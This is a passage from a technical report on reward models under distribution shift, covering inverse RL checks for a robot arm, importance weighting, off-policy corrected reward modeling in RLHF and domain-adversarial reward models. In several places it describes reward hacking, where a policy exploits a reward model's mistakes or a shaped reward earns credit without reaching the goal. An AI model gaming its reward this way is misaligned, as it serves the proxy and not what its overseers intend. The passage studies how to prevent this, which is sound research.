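These results suggest several checks, although nobody has tested them together on a physical robot:

- Record skilled behaviour under at least two dynamics in which the same command has clearly different effects, for example with and without a weight on the robot's wrist. A different room with the same arm may add little.
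- If a small table of states can describe the task, estimate the transitions in each setting and compute $\theta_2$ with a singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation. The estimate of its sine is only about as accurate as the estimated transitions, so an angle of a degree or two may really be zero.
- Remove the motor commands from the reward model's inputs if the true reward doesn't depend on them. If it includes a known cost for commands, compute that cost separately.
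- Search for a rival reward that explains the recordings almost as well, and train a policy on each reward in a simulation of the new dynamics. If the policies differ, the recordings haven't settled the question.
- Use the same discount factor in the homes as in the laboratory.

Retraining a policy on the inferred reward in the original laboratory is a weaker check. It can expose a reward that fits badly, but a shaped reward would pass, as it did in the first corridor.

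### When the arm is heavier outside the laboratory

In one of Finn and colleagues' tests of S3G, the arm could be 100 times heavier in the unlabeled settings than in the labeled ones. If gravity and friction are ignored, the same motor command would then move it about a hundredth as far from rest. Suppose the inferred reward includes shaping that credits each command with the distance it moved the light arm toward the target. A command that moved the light arm 10 centimetres would move the heavy arm about 1 millimetre but still receive credit for 10 centimetres. The heavy arm could receive that credit many times along the way, so pushing slowly might give more total reward than reaching the target.

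S3G still did well on that task, so no such problem seems to have ruined it. The guarantee for a single demonstrator doesn't explain this, because it is useful only when the change in dynamics is small. It also assumes that the demonstrations are nearly optimal under the inferred reward in their own environment, which S3G doesn't enforce because it compares laboratory runs with runs made under other dynamics. S3G probably succeeded partly because it kept updating its reward on runs with the heavy arm, which would have lowered the score of any behaviour unlike the successful laboratory runs.

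A team using S3G can easily get a second demonstrator because it trains its demonstrators itself. It can bolt a weight to the arm in the laboratory, where it can still measure the reward, then train another agent and give S3G the runs from both agents. Laboratory runs with a range of masses would also work, provided the masses differ enough to change what the commands do.

The team also has the measured rewards from the laboratory. Two rewards that differ by non-constant shaping assign different values to the same step, so these measurements can resolve most of the ambiguity that behaviour leaves. But fitting the reward model to them would also remove the helpful guidance that may explain S3G's lead on the obstacle task. The team could restore the guidance by learning a potential $\Phi$ from the successful runs and adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the fitted reward, where $s'$ is the arm's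 actual next state. This bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the arm weighs.

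## Reweighting labeled data towards the new conditions

A team that has measured rewards in the laboratory doesn't have to infer them from behaviour. If the labels include at least a few examples of every condition the robot will meet, the team can reuse them with *importance weighting*. Dim rooms make up 1% of the mug robot's labeled images but half of its attempts in homes, so each dim label would count for more and each bright one for less, until the weighted labels have the same mix of lighting as the homes.

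### The weighted loss

Let $\ell(x,r;\theta)$ be the reward model's loss on an input $x$ with reward $r$, such as the squared error. The team wants the average loss in the homes, where inputs follow a distribution $q$, but its labels come from $p$. The importance weight $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$ from the coverage bound turns one average into the other:

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\mathbb{E}_{r\mid x}[\ell]=\sum_x p(x)\,w(x)\,\mathbb{E}_{r\mid x}[\ell]$$

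The team can estimate the right-hand side by averaging $w(x_i)\,\ell(x_i,r_i;\theta)$ over its labels, then minimise that average over $\theta$. A label with weight 3 counts as much as three copies of it. Dim images get a weight of $0.5/0.01=50$ and bright ones get $0.5/0.99$, or about 0.51.

The derivation uses the same $\mathbb{E}_{r\mid x}$ on both sides, so it assumes covariate shift. If a household's reward rule differs from the laboratory's, weighting only makes the model fit the laboratory's rule more closely on the household's inputs. Weighting also can't help with the batteries that nobody labeled, because they have no loss to weight. It helps most when the model is misspecified, like the straight line fitted to $x^2$.

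### Ten labels that do half of the work

Out of 1,000 labels, about ten are dim. After weighting, each of them carries 5% of the total weight, so a single mistake in labeling can noticeably change the fit. The *effective sample size* measures this loss of information:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{10\times50^2+990\times0.505^2}\approx40$$

If all the labels are equally noisy, a weighted average of the 1,000 labels is as noisy as a plain average of 40. With many labels, the effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is close to $n/C^2$, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient (5.0 here).

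Labeling another 100 laboratory images at random would raise the effective sample size to about 44, while labeling another 100 dim ones and recomputing the weights would raise it to about 400. A team that can still collect labels should therefore label dim images before trying more sophisticated weights.

### Flattened and relative weights

When more labels aren't available, the team can accept some bias in return for less noise. Shimodaira proposed *flattening*, which raises each weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\eta$ to 1 leaves the weights as they are, and setting it to 0 makes them all equal. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, proposed *relative* weights, which compare the new distribution with a mixture of the old and the new:

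$$w_\alpha(x)=\frac{q(x)}{\alpha\,p(x)+(1-\alpha)\,q(x)}$$

A relative weight can't exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 10 when $\alpha$ is 0.9. For a dim image, the weight is $0.5/(0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.5)\approx8.5$. The table shows both methods applied to the 1,000 labels.

| Weights | Dim image | Bright image | Dim images' share of the total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
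| None | 1 | 1 | 1% | 1,000 |
| Flattened, $\eta=0.5$ | 7.1 | 0.71 | 9% | 600 |
| Relative, $\alpha=0.9$ | 8.5 | 0.53 | 14% | 374 |
| Full | 50 | 0.51 | 50% | 40 |

Neither compromise fits the model to the homes, where half of the images are dim. The team can choose between settings with *importance-weighted cross-validation*, which scores each fit on held-out labels using the full weights. But if the team holds out a fifth of the labels, the score depends on about two dim images.

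Papers define $\alpha$ differently. In *Meta-Learning for Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2021), $\alpha$ multiplies the new distribution instead of the old one, so the weights in the table would have $\alpha = 0.1$.

### Estimating the weights

So far the two distributions have been known. For camera images nobody can write down $p$ or $q$, but the team only needs their ratio, and a classifier that predicts where each image came from can supply it. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) sets out the formula:

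$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{home}\mid x)}{P(\text{lab}\mid x)}\times\frac{n_{\text{lab}}}{n_{\text{home}}}$$

Suppose the team has 1,000 laboratory images, 10 of them dim, and 4,000 home images, 2,000 of them dim. A perfect classifier gives a dim image a probability of 2,000/2,010, or 99.5%, of coming from a home. The odds are 200 to 1, and multiplying them by 1,000/4,000 to adjust for the larger number of home images gives the correct weight of 50.

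A small error in the probability greatly changes the weight. If the classifier outputs 99.0%, the weight falls to about 25, and if it outputs 99.8%, the weight rises to about 125. Either error would barely change the classifier's measured accuracy. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models* reports that Awaya and colleagues (2025) found severe bias in ratios estimated with classifiers when the two samples had different sizes or overlapped poorly. Both are likely when a robot practises freely in homes and has few labels from the laboratory. Estimating a relative weight directly is generally more robust to both problems. Yamada and colleagues similarly argue that relative ratios are always smoother than ordinary ones and so easier to estimate.

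Weighting for irrelevant differences also adds noise, even if the team knows the weights exactly. Suppose 2% of the laboratory images show patterned wallpaper, compared with 40% of the home images, and the wallpaper is unrelated to the lighting or the reward. Correctly weighting for both lighting and wallpaper would cut the effective sample size from 40 to about 5, with no benefit.

Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, address this problem by first training a network on the source labels to compress each input into a few features that predict the label. They then estimate the weights from those features alone and fit a weighted predictor on top. With $p$ input dimensions, $d$ features and a smoothness $\beta$ for the functions involved, their bound on the error for $n$ labels improves from about $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+p)}$ to $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$.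 For $\beta=2$, halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels with four features, compared with $2^{52}$ times as many with 100 input dimensions.

These rates assume that the features keep everything in the input that is relevant to the label, in both conditions. The network learns its features from the source labels, so if it drops information that matters only in dim rooms, the weights can't restore it. In experiments on six datasets, the method had the highest average accuracy of four variants, which differed in whether they used the learned features and the weights.

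### Off-policy corrected reward modeling

With language models, developers avoid the estimation problem because they can compute the ratio of response probabilities directly. Ackermann and colleagues use this ratio in a correction they call *off-policy corrected reward modeling* (OCRM).

Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the reward model's average loss on pairs of responses from the $i$-th policy. The labels come from policy 1, so unlimited labels lead to the parameters $\theta_1$ that minimise $L_1$. The team needs the parameters $\theta_i$ that minimise $L_i$, and by definition

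$$L_i(\theta_1)\ge L_i(\theta_i)$$

If the reward model is misspecified, the two sides are usually equal only at the start of training. Such an estimate is *inconsistent*, because more labels bring it closer to $\theta_1$ instead of $\theta_i$. The policy updates use the reward model's scores, so they are inconsistent too.

OCRM replaces $L_1$ with a weighted loss. For a prompt $s$ with a preferred response $a_w$ and a rejected response $a_l$, the weight is

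$$w=\frac{P(s)\,\pi_i(a_w\mid s)\,\pi_i(a_l\mid s)\,P(a_w\succ a_l\mid s)}{P(s)\,\pi_1(a_w\mid s)\,\pi_1(a_l\mid s)\,P(a_w\succ a_l\mid s)}=\frac{\pi_i(a_w\mid s)\,\pi_i(a_l\mid s)}{\pi_1(a_w\mid s)\,\pi_1(a_l\mid s)}$$

The probability of the prompt and the probability that people prefer $a_w$ both cancel, because the prompts and people's judgment stay the same. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so in theory there is always full overlap.

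Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), an earlier method, uses only the current model's probability and doesn't divide by the early model's. Suppose one response has gone from 0.1% to 5% of answers, and another has stayed at 10%. The correct ratios are 50 and 1, but WPO would use 0.05 and 0.10, giving the first response half as much weight as the second. Ackermann and colleagues show that WPO's weights are correct only if all responses are equally likely under the early model.

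Retraining the reward model after every policy update would be too slow, so OCRM works in stages:

1. Train a reward model on the labeled pairs in the usual way.
2. Train the policy on its scores for 100,000 samples.
3. Compute the weight of every labeled pair under the current policy, and retrain the reward model on the same pairs with those weights.
4. Reset the critic and the optimiser's internal state, then go back to step 2 with the new reward model.

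OCRM also changes the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. In ordinary RLHF, the penalty is proportional to the KL divergence between the current policy and the early model. From the second stage on, OCRM instead measures the divergence from the policy at the end of the previous stage, since the reweighted reward model should be most accurate near that policy.

Ackermann and colleagues also prove a bound. If no weight exceeds $W$, no single loss exceeds $C_\ell$, and $\tilde\theta$ are the parameters fitted to $N$ weighted pairs, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

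$$L_i(\tilde\theta)-L_i(\theta_i)\le4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N+W\,C_\ell\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

where $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily the reward model could fit random labels. Both terms shrink to zero as $N$ grows, so the weighted fit approaches the right target. But both also grow in proportion to $W$. With 1,000 pairs, rewards between 0 and 1, $\delta=0.05$ and a largest weight of 50, the second term alone is about 5.6, although the loss itself can't exceed 1.3.

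For whole responses, the weights are much larger than 50. In the earlier example, an answer has 200 word choices and training shifts each one from 50:50 to 60:40. The average squared weight for a pair of such answers is $1.04^{400}$, or about 6.5 million, so even a few hundred thousand labeled pairs would have an effective sample size below one. Ackermann and colleagues therefore used relative weights with $\alpha=0.9$ in their language-model experiments and flattened them further with $\eta=0.001$. The bound doesn't cover that version, which no longer minimises an estimate of $L_i$.

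### Results against a gold reward model

Large tests with human raters are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues instead used a reward model with 8 billion parameters, the *gold* model. They used it to label the better response in each of 278,496 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. After training the policies, they used the gold model to compare each policy's responses with the reference responses in the dataset. The policies were fine-tuned versions of Pythia and Qwen 2.5, two families of open language models, and the tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. The table gives the win rates. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

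| Task and model | Before RL | DPO | Standard RL | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

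Standard RL is PPO, except for the 6.9B model, where both standard RL and OCRM used GRPO, a related algorithm. OCRM gains at least 9 points over either alternative on summaries, and 2 to 3 points over the better one on the chatbot task. Only the first row averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for OCRM, so the chatbot gains could be due to chance.

Ackermann and colleagues repeated the first test with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano as both labeler and judge. The model rated each pair in both orders, and they counted the pair as a tie if the two answers disagreed. PPO won 57.0% of comparisons and OCRM won 70.4%, so OCRM's gain over PPO is unlikely to come from a quirk of the gold model. They did not report a test of OCRM with human labels.

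On eight GPUs, PPO took 549 minutes and OCRM took 653. The increase is modest because generating responses takes far longer than retraining the reward model. In a single run, going from three to five stages raised the win rate from 71.7% to 74.9%, with most of the rise in the fourth stage.

### How much of the gain comes from the weights

OCRM changes several things at once, and Ackermann and colleagues tested some of them separately on summaries with Pythia 1B, using one random seed:

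| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the critic and optimiser | 60.0% |
| PPO, with the moved KL reference | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points. The rest of the method accounts for the other 4.2 points, little more than the spread between seeds. Part of the benefit of moving the reference may come from weakening the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues weakened it directly in PPO, which helped but did not match OCRM.

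The weights barely differ from 1. With $\alpha=0.9$, no pair's weight can exceed 10 before flattening, or $10^{0.001}\approx1.002$ after it, and even a pair that has become $10^{43}$ times less likely under the current policy still has a weight of about 0.9. The appendix suggests that $\eta=0.001$ roughly averages the probability ratio over tokens (words and word fragments) in the chatbot task, where responses have 106 tokens. But a pair of responses has 212 tokens, so such an average needs an $\eta$ of about 0.005, nearly five times the value used.

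The appendix also tests other values of $\eta$, in two-stage runs without the relative weights. Win rates were 74.3% at 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. At 0.03 the weights are no longer trivial, since a difference of 100 between two pairs' log-ratios would change their relative weight by a factor of 20. The win rate shows no trend with $\eta$, and the spread between the four settings is as large as the 4.2 points that the weights might explain. It seems more likely that the weights do little in these runs than that stronger weights remove bias and add noise in similar amounts.

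The remaining gain could come from retraining the reward model, even without the reweighting. A second reward model trained on the same pairs will probably make somewhat different mistakes, so a policy that has learned to exploit the first model's mistakes would lose some of that advantage. An experiment with $\eta=0$ would separate the two explanations, because it would retrain the reward model with equal weights and change nothing else. Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes one.

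The better evidence for weighting itself comes from a small demonstration in which the action is a point on a plane. The reward model had only four hidden units, so it couldn't fit the bumpy true reward everywhere. The weights were neither flattened nor relative. PPO's true reward rose and then fell as the reward model became inaccurate near the new policy. With reweighting every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the best policy in three stages. In theory, weighting should help when the model is small and there are few dimensions, as here, but this test also lacked an unweighted control.

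A later comparison supports the full method. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested OCRM on summaries with Pythia 1B and a different RL algorithm, Dr.GRPO. The win rate was 21.0% without OCRM and 57.6% with it, in a single run. SignCert-PO, which changes only the policy updates, reached 60.0% alone and 62.3% combined with OCRM. However, the paper describes OCRM as retraining the reward model on the current policy's responses, whereas the original method reuses the old pairs, so the two procedures may differ.

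### Weights in networks that fit every label

Even full weights can lose their effect in a large network. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but the effect mostly disappeared after enough passes through the data. At the end of training, 17 networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images on average. Networks trained with the same class weights but different random starting values agreed on 78%, so changing the class weights affected the predictions no more than changing the random start did.

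The reason lies in the loss function. The Bradley-Terry loss on a comparison depends on the margin $m$, the score of the preferred option minus the score of the other. For large margins it is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ turns it into

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 50 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by $\ln50\approx3.9$. That matters when margins are around 5. But a network that gets every training comparison right can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores, and once margins reach 100, a difference of 3.9 is negligible. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) analyzes this formally. When a linear model can separate the training data, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which doesn't depend on the weights.

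Reward models use the same loss, so the result applies to them if they train until they fit every comparison. If a model still gets some comparisons wrong, the weights continue to affect how it trades one error against another. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. The most strongly weighted versions took over 100 passes through the data to settle, compared with the usual three or four. A reward model that stops after a few passes may therefore keep much of the weights' effect. But the strength of the correction then depends partly on the length of training, and the theory of importance weighting gives no rule for how long to train.

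In Byrd and Lipton's tests, L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, restored some of the effect of weighting, but dropout, another common form of regularisation, didn't. They weighted examples by class, which isn't quite the situation of a team with dim and bright rooms. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small follow-up, found little difference in a test with shifted inputs, but its dataset may not have suited the question.

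*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji et al., 2021) showed that the problem comes from the exponential tail of the loss, not the size of the network. The paper replaced that loss with one that falls off like $1/m^{a}$, where $m$ is the margin and $a$ is a chosen power. With $a=1$, a label with a weight of 50 has the same loss as an ordinary label only when its margin is 50 times as large, however long training runs. In image tests where the networks fitted every training example, those trained with the new weighted loss were up to 9% more accurate than those trained with the usual weighted loss.

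Their theory also supports weights larger than the true ratio. For two classes in a ratio of 10 to 1, the best weight on the rare class was about $10^3$ instead of 10, because it kept the two classes' gradients in balance during training. The analysis covers linear models with two classes and far more input dimensions than examples. In experiments with real networks, raising the ratio to the smaller powers of 1.5 and 2 helped. None of these papers tested the new loss on a reward model.

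Dropping examples from the over-represented group instead of weighting also kept its effect in Byrd and Lipton's networks, and Wang and colleagues found it a strong baseline. With this method, the mug robot's team would train on the ten dim labels and ten of the bright ones. Stopping training early uses all 1,000 labels, and Wang and colleagues chose when to stop by weighted accuracy on held-out data. For the robot, that accuracy would depend mostly on the few dim images the team held out.

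## Training reward models on features shared by both domains

If every labeled comparison is in English, reweighting them cannot make them cover Korean. But a network trained on them could still judge Korean answers if it extracted features that both languages share, such as how well an answer addresses its question. *Domain-adversarial training* tries to learn such features from labeled source data and unlabeled target data.

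### A critic and an encoder

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, combined three networks. An encoder turns each input into features. A label predictor predicts the label from those features and trains only on source data. A domain classifier predicts from the same features whether the input came from the source or the target, so it needs no labels beyond each input's origin. The encoder is trained to lower the label predictor's loss and raise the domain classifier's loss. To raise the domain classifier's loss, a *gradient reversal layer* passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the way back. A single ordinary training step can then improve the domain classifier while making the features harder to classify by domain.

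The method follows from the domain adaptation bound given earlier. The label predictor lowers the source error, and the encoder lowers the distance between the two sets of inputs. Training does not lower the remaining term, $\lambda$, which is the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on both domains.

If the two domains start far apart, the domain classifier soon becomes almost perfect. Moving the features slightly then hardly changes its predictions, so the encoder gets almost no gradient. *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2017) replaces the classifier with a *critic* that estimates the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. If all the source features are at 0 and all the target features are at 5, the distance is 5.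 Moving the target features to 4.9 reduces the distance to 4.9, even though a classifier would still separate the two sets perfectly.

A network can estimate this distance because it also equals

$$W_1(P,Q)=\sup_{\|f\|_L\le1}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}[f(z)]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}[f(z)]$$

where the condition on $f$ means that its value changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. The critic plays the part of $f$.

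### DIAL

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, applied this to reward models in a method called DIAL. They took a small language model, Gemma-2b, removed its output layer and added two heads that each turn the model's embedding (its internal features for a prompt and response) into one number. The reward head is a single linear layer. The critic head is a small network with two hidden layers. Each training step has three parts:

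1. With the language model frozen, the critic $d$ trains to raise $\mathcal{L}_{\text{wd}}-\lambda_{gp}\mathcal{L}_{\text{grad}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{wd}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[d]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[d]$ is the estimated distance and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{grad}}=\mathbb{E}\big[(\|\nabla d\|-1)^2\big]$ is a *gradient penalty*, which keeps the critic's slope close to 1. The penalty applies at source embeddings, target embeddings and random points between them.
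2. With the critic frozen, the language model trains to lower $\mathcal{L}_{\text{wd}}$.
3. The language model and the reward head train on the labeled source comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The paper gives the loss in the third part as $\mathbb{E}[\log\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))]$, where $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one, and describes it as a quantity to minimise, but the formula is missing a minus sign. Its value is −0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher and −2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so minimising it would train the model to score rejected responses higher. The paper's pseudocode has the correct sign, but it adds the estimated distance to the total loss for the language model and subtracts the same quantity for the critic, so the two terms cancel if the code is copied literally. An implementation has to compute the distance twice,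 once with each network frozen.

### Four tests

Wu and Choudhury compared DIAL with a reward model trained only on the source labels and with two simpler methods, one that adds a loss for generating the chosen source responses and one that adds next-word prediction on target text. They also trained a reward model on target labels to show what was achievable. The table gives accuracy on comparisons for the first three tests and, for the essays, the Spearman correlation with human scores, which measures agreement in ranking.

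| Source and target | Source labels only | Better of the simpler methods | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.621 | 0.62 | 0.661 | 0.66 |
| Formal rewrites to original forum posts | 0.671 | 0.65 | 0.703 | 0.73 |
| Ten labeled examples to the full dataset | 0.845 | 0.748 | 0.920 | 0.999 |
| Short argument fragments to full essays | 0.508 | 0.562 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

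DIAL matched the model trained on target labels across languages and closed about half of the gap on the forum posts. On the essays it closed only about a seventh of the gap, and a simpler method did slightly better, though the difference is well within the variation between random seeds.

The first three tests suit the method because their labeled and unlabeled data are closely matched. For the language test, Wu and Choudhury machine-translated questions and answers from Reddit and kept the original readers' votes as the correct answers, so the Korean comparisons have the same topics and winners as English ones. The forum posts and their formal rewrites also share one set of votes, and the ten labeled examples come from the same dataset as the 130,000 unlabeled ones. Only in the essay test did people label the target items separately. The fragments were 10 to 100 words long and the essays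 200 to 600, so part of the difficulty may come from length, but what makes a good thesis statement may also differ from what makes a good essay. Moving a reward model to a new country or task is more like the essay test than the other three.

In another test, the reward model had to pick the odd item out of five, such as a cake in a list of fruit. A model trained only on lists of fruit can learn the rule "not a fruit", which is useless for lists of sauces. Across 20 pairs of food categories, the model trained with only source labels averaged 32% accuracy and DIAL averaged 56%, compared with 20% for guessing.

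### Following the policy during training

Wu and Choudhury also used DIAL against the drift that Ackermann and colleagues addressed with importance weights. For DIAL, the source domain was the labeled comparisons and the target domain was the current policy's responses. After each round of PPO, Wu and Choudhury sampled one response to every training prompt and adapted the reward model to those responses. The 227 prompts came from a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones, such as how to kill a Python process. Over three seeds, the true reward on held-out prompts rose faster and ended higher with DIAL than with a fixed reward model. The paper reports this result only in graphs, and the task is narrow because each response is either right or wrong. DIAL has not been compared with reweighting on the same task.

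### What the theorem assumes

The paper's guarantee concerns a model's error in a domain, defined as the average of $\sigma(r(\text{loser})-r(\text{winner}))$. This is the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the wrong choice. If the reward model's score changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between inputs, the theorem states that

$$\epsilon_T\le\epsilon_S+\tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T)$$

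where $\epsilon_S$ and $\epsilon_T$ are the source and target errors, and $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are the distributions of single prompt-response pairs.

The theorem assumes one true reward for both domains. This excludes concept shift but isn't strong enough to support the proof, which rewrites the error as an average of a function $h_r(x,y)$ over single responses and uses the same $h_r$ in both domains. A response's contribution to the error depends on whether it won or lost its comparison, and $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ don't contain that information.

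Suppose each response is a point on a line and the model gives the point $z$ a score of $10z$. In the source, the two responses are at 0 and 1, and people prefer the one at 1. In the target, they are at 0.01 and 1.01, and people prefer the one at 0.01. A single reward function can produce both preferences because the domains share no points. With $K=10$ and a distance of 0.01, the theorem limits the target error to about 0.05, but the actual error is above 0.999.

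Measuring the distance between whole comparisons, with the loser and winner in order, would fix the proof, but that requires target labels. Another option is to assume that the true reward also changes only gradually, which would exclude this example and may be reasonable for many tasks.

A second gap between the theorem and the algorithm is that the theorem uses the distance between the texts themselves, which training cannot change, while DIAL reduces the distance between their embeddings. Applying the theorem to the embeddings would require assuming that two responses with the same embedding deserve the same reward in both domains, and training the encoder can make that assumption false.

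### Features that match while preferences reverse

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues constructed an example of this in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019). The same construction works with answer lengths. Suppose readers like answers of 50 to 250 words and dislike all others. The labeled answers are spread evenly between 0 and 100 words, and the unlabeled ones between 200 and 300. The encoder replaces each length with its position in its own domain's range, so 0 and 200 words both become 0, and 100 and 300 words both become 1.

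The features now match perfectly, so no critic can separate the domains. The reward head learns from the source labels that positions above 0.5 are good, and it fits every label. In the target, a position above 0.5 means more than 250 words, so the head is wrong about every unlabeled answer. No other head has a lower total error, because the correct answer at each position is opposite in the two domains, and any rule's two error rates therefore add up to 100%. A rule based on the original lengths could have been right in both domains, so the encoder itself raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.

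An encoder that reversed the order in the target, so that 300 words became 0 and 200 words became 1, would match the features and fit the source labels just as well, and its reward head would be right about every answer. The team can't determine from the training data which encoder it has. The impossibility theorems show the same limit, and *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) shows it with another example, discussed below.

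Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, add that an encoder can discard information that the reward needs. For example, Korean verb endings mark how formally the writer addresses the reader, and English has no close equivalent. A critic could use those endings to recognise Korean text, so training against it would push the encoder to remove them. Removing them would not raise the preference loss, because the English labels don't depend on them. If Korean readers care whether an answer addresses them politely, the adapted reward model could then no longer take that into account. DIAL's language test could not reveal this problem, because its correct answers were the votes of people who had read the English.

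### When unlabeled data can settle the question

Sometimes the target inputs leave only one feature that an encoder can keep if it has to match the two domains. Suppose people prefer polite answers, and in the source every polite answer is short and every rude one is long. In the target, the polite answers are long and the rude ones short. An encoder could keep only length or only politeness. Either feature has the same distribution in both domains and fits the source labels, but a reward model based on length gets every target answer wrong. Johansson and colleagues give this example in geometric form. If all the target answers instead have the same medium length, length no longer matches between the domains, so an encoder that makes the features match has to keep politeness. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) analyses both versions and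 finds that adaptation succeeds in the second.

This probably explains DIAL's results on the odd-one-out task. Fruit is common in lists of fruit and rare in lists of sauces, so "is a fruit" doesn't match across the domains, whereas "differs from the other items" does. Wu and Choudhury describe a case where DIAL would fail. If each source list contains fruit and one vegetable, and each target list contains vegetables and one fruit, the model can match the domains and still learn "not a fruit". Taking one right and one wrong answer from each list makes half of the answers fruit in both domains, so the critic detects no mismatch, but the rule gives the wrong answer for every target list. They suggest using more varied target data, which would leave fewer false matches.

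### When one domain has more good answers

Matching also fails if the domains contain different proportions of good answers. If the features have the same distribution, so do the predictions, as *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) points out. Suppose half of the source answers are good and 90% of the target answers are. A classifier that is right about the whole source calls half of the answers good in both domains, so it is wrong about at least 40% of the target. Zhao and colleagues proved a general lower bound on the combined error,

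$$\epsilon_S+\epsilon_T\ge\tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\big)^2$$

which holds when the label distributions $Y$ differ by at least as much as the feature distributions $Z$. Here $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of difference between distributions that runs from 0 to 1. For this example the bound is only about 7%, and they acknowledge that it isn't always the tightest.

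They then trained Ganin and colleagues' method to recognise handwritten and printed digits across three datasets with different proportions of each digit. In all four tests, accuracy on the target rose within ten iterations, then declined gradually while accuracy on the source kept improving. A team without target labels couldn't see the peak, so it wouldn't know when to stop. DIAL has a similar difficulty. To keep training stable, Wu and Choudhury needed extra weight decay for the forum posts and a lower learning rate for the ten-example test.

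Johansson and colleagues removed some digits from the target and left the source complete. The source labels covered every digit left in the target, so ordinary training on the source was enough, but domain-adversarial training did steadily worse as they removed more digits. A classifier fitted to the domain-adversarial features with target labels was almost as good as one trained entirely on target labels. In this experiment, the encoder had kept the information needed for classification, and the error came from forcing the two distributions to match.

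The problem doesn't arise in DIAL's first three tests, because every comparison in either domain has one chosen and one rejected response. When DIAL adapts to a policy during PPO, however, most of the policy's responses become good as it improves, while half of the labeled responses are still rejected ones. If the features matched perfectly, the policy's average score would equal the labeled responses' average score no matter how much the policy had improved. DIAL still helped in that test, perhaps because the distance had a weight of only 0.01 in the training loss, so the features were matched only loosely.

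### Alternatives to matching everything

One reply is to match the features separately for good and bad answers. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) formalises this as

$$P_S(Z\mid Y=y)=P_T(Z\mid Y=y)\quad\text{for every label }y$$

The proportions of good answers can then differ between the domains. In the example with answer lengths, the first encoder fails the condition and the reversed one meets it. But a team has no target labels, so it must estimate them. If the estimates come from a reward model that has the preferences backwards, they would make the mistake look correct.

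Johansson and colleagues propose requiring only that the labeled features cover the target ones. If 90% of the target answers are good, the labeled data doesn't need the same proportion, only enough good answers for importance weights to correct the difference in frequency. Their bound on the target error has three parts: the weighted error on the labeled data, a penalty for target features that are rare or absent there, and a term for information the encoder has lost. The team can estimate the first two from its data but not the third. To limit the loss of information, Johansson and colleagues suggest training the encoder so that a second network can reconstruct the input from the features.

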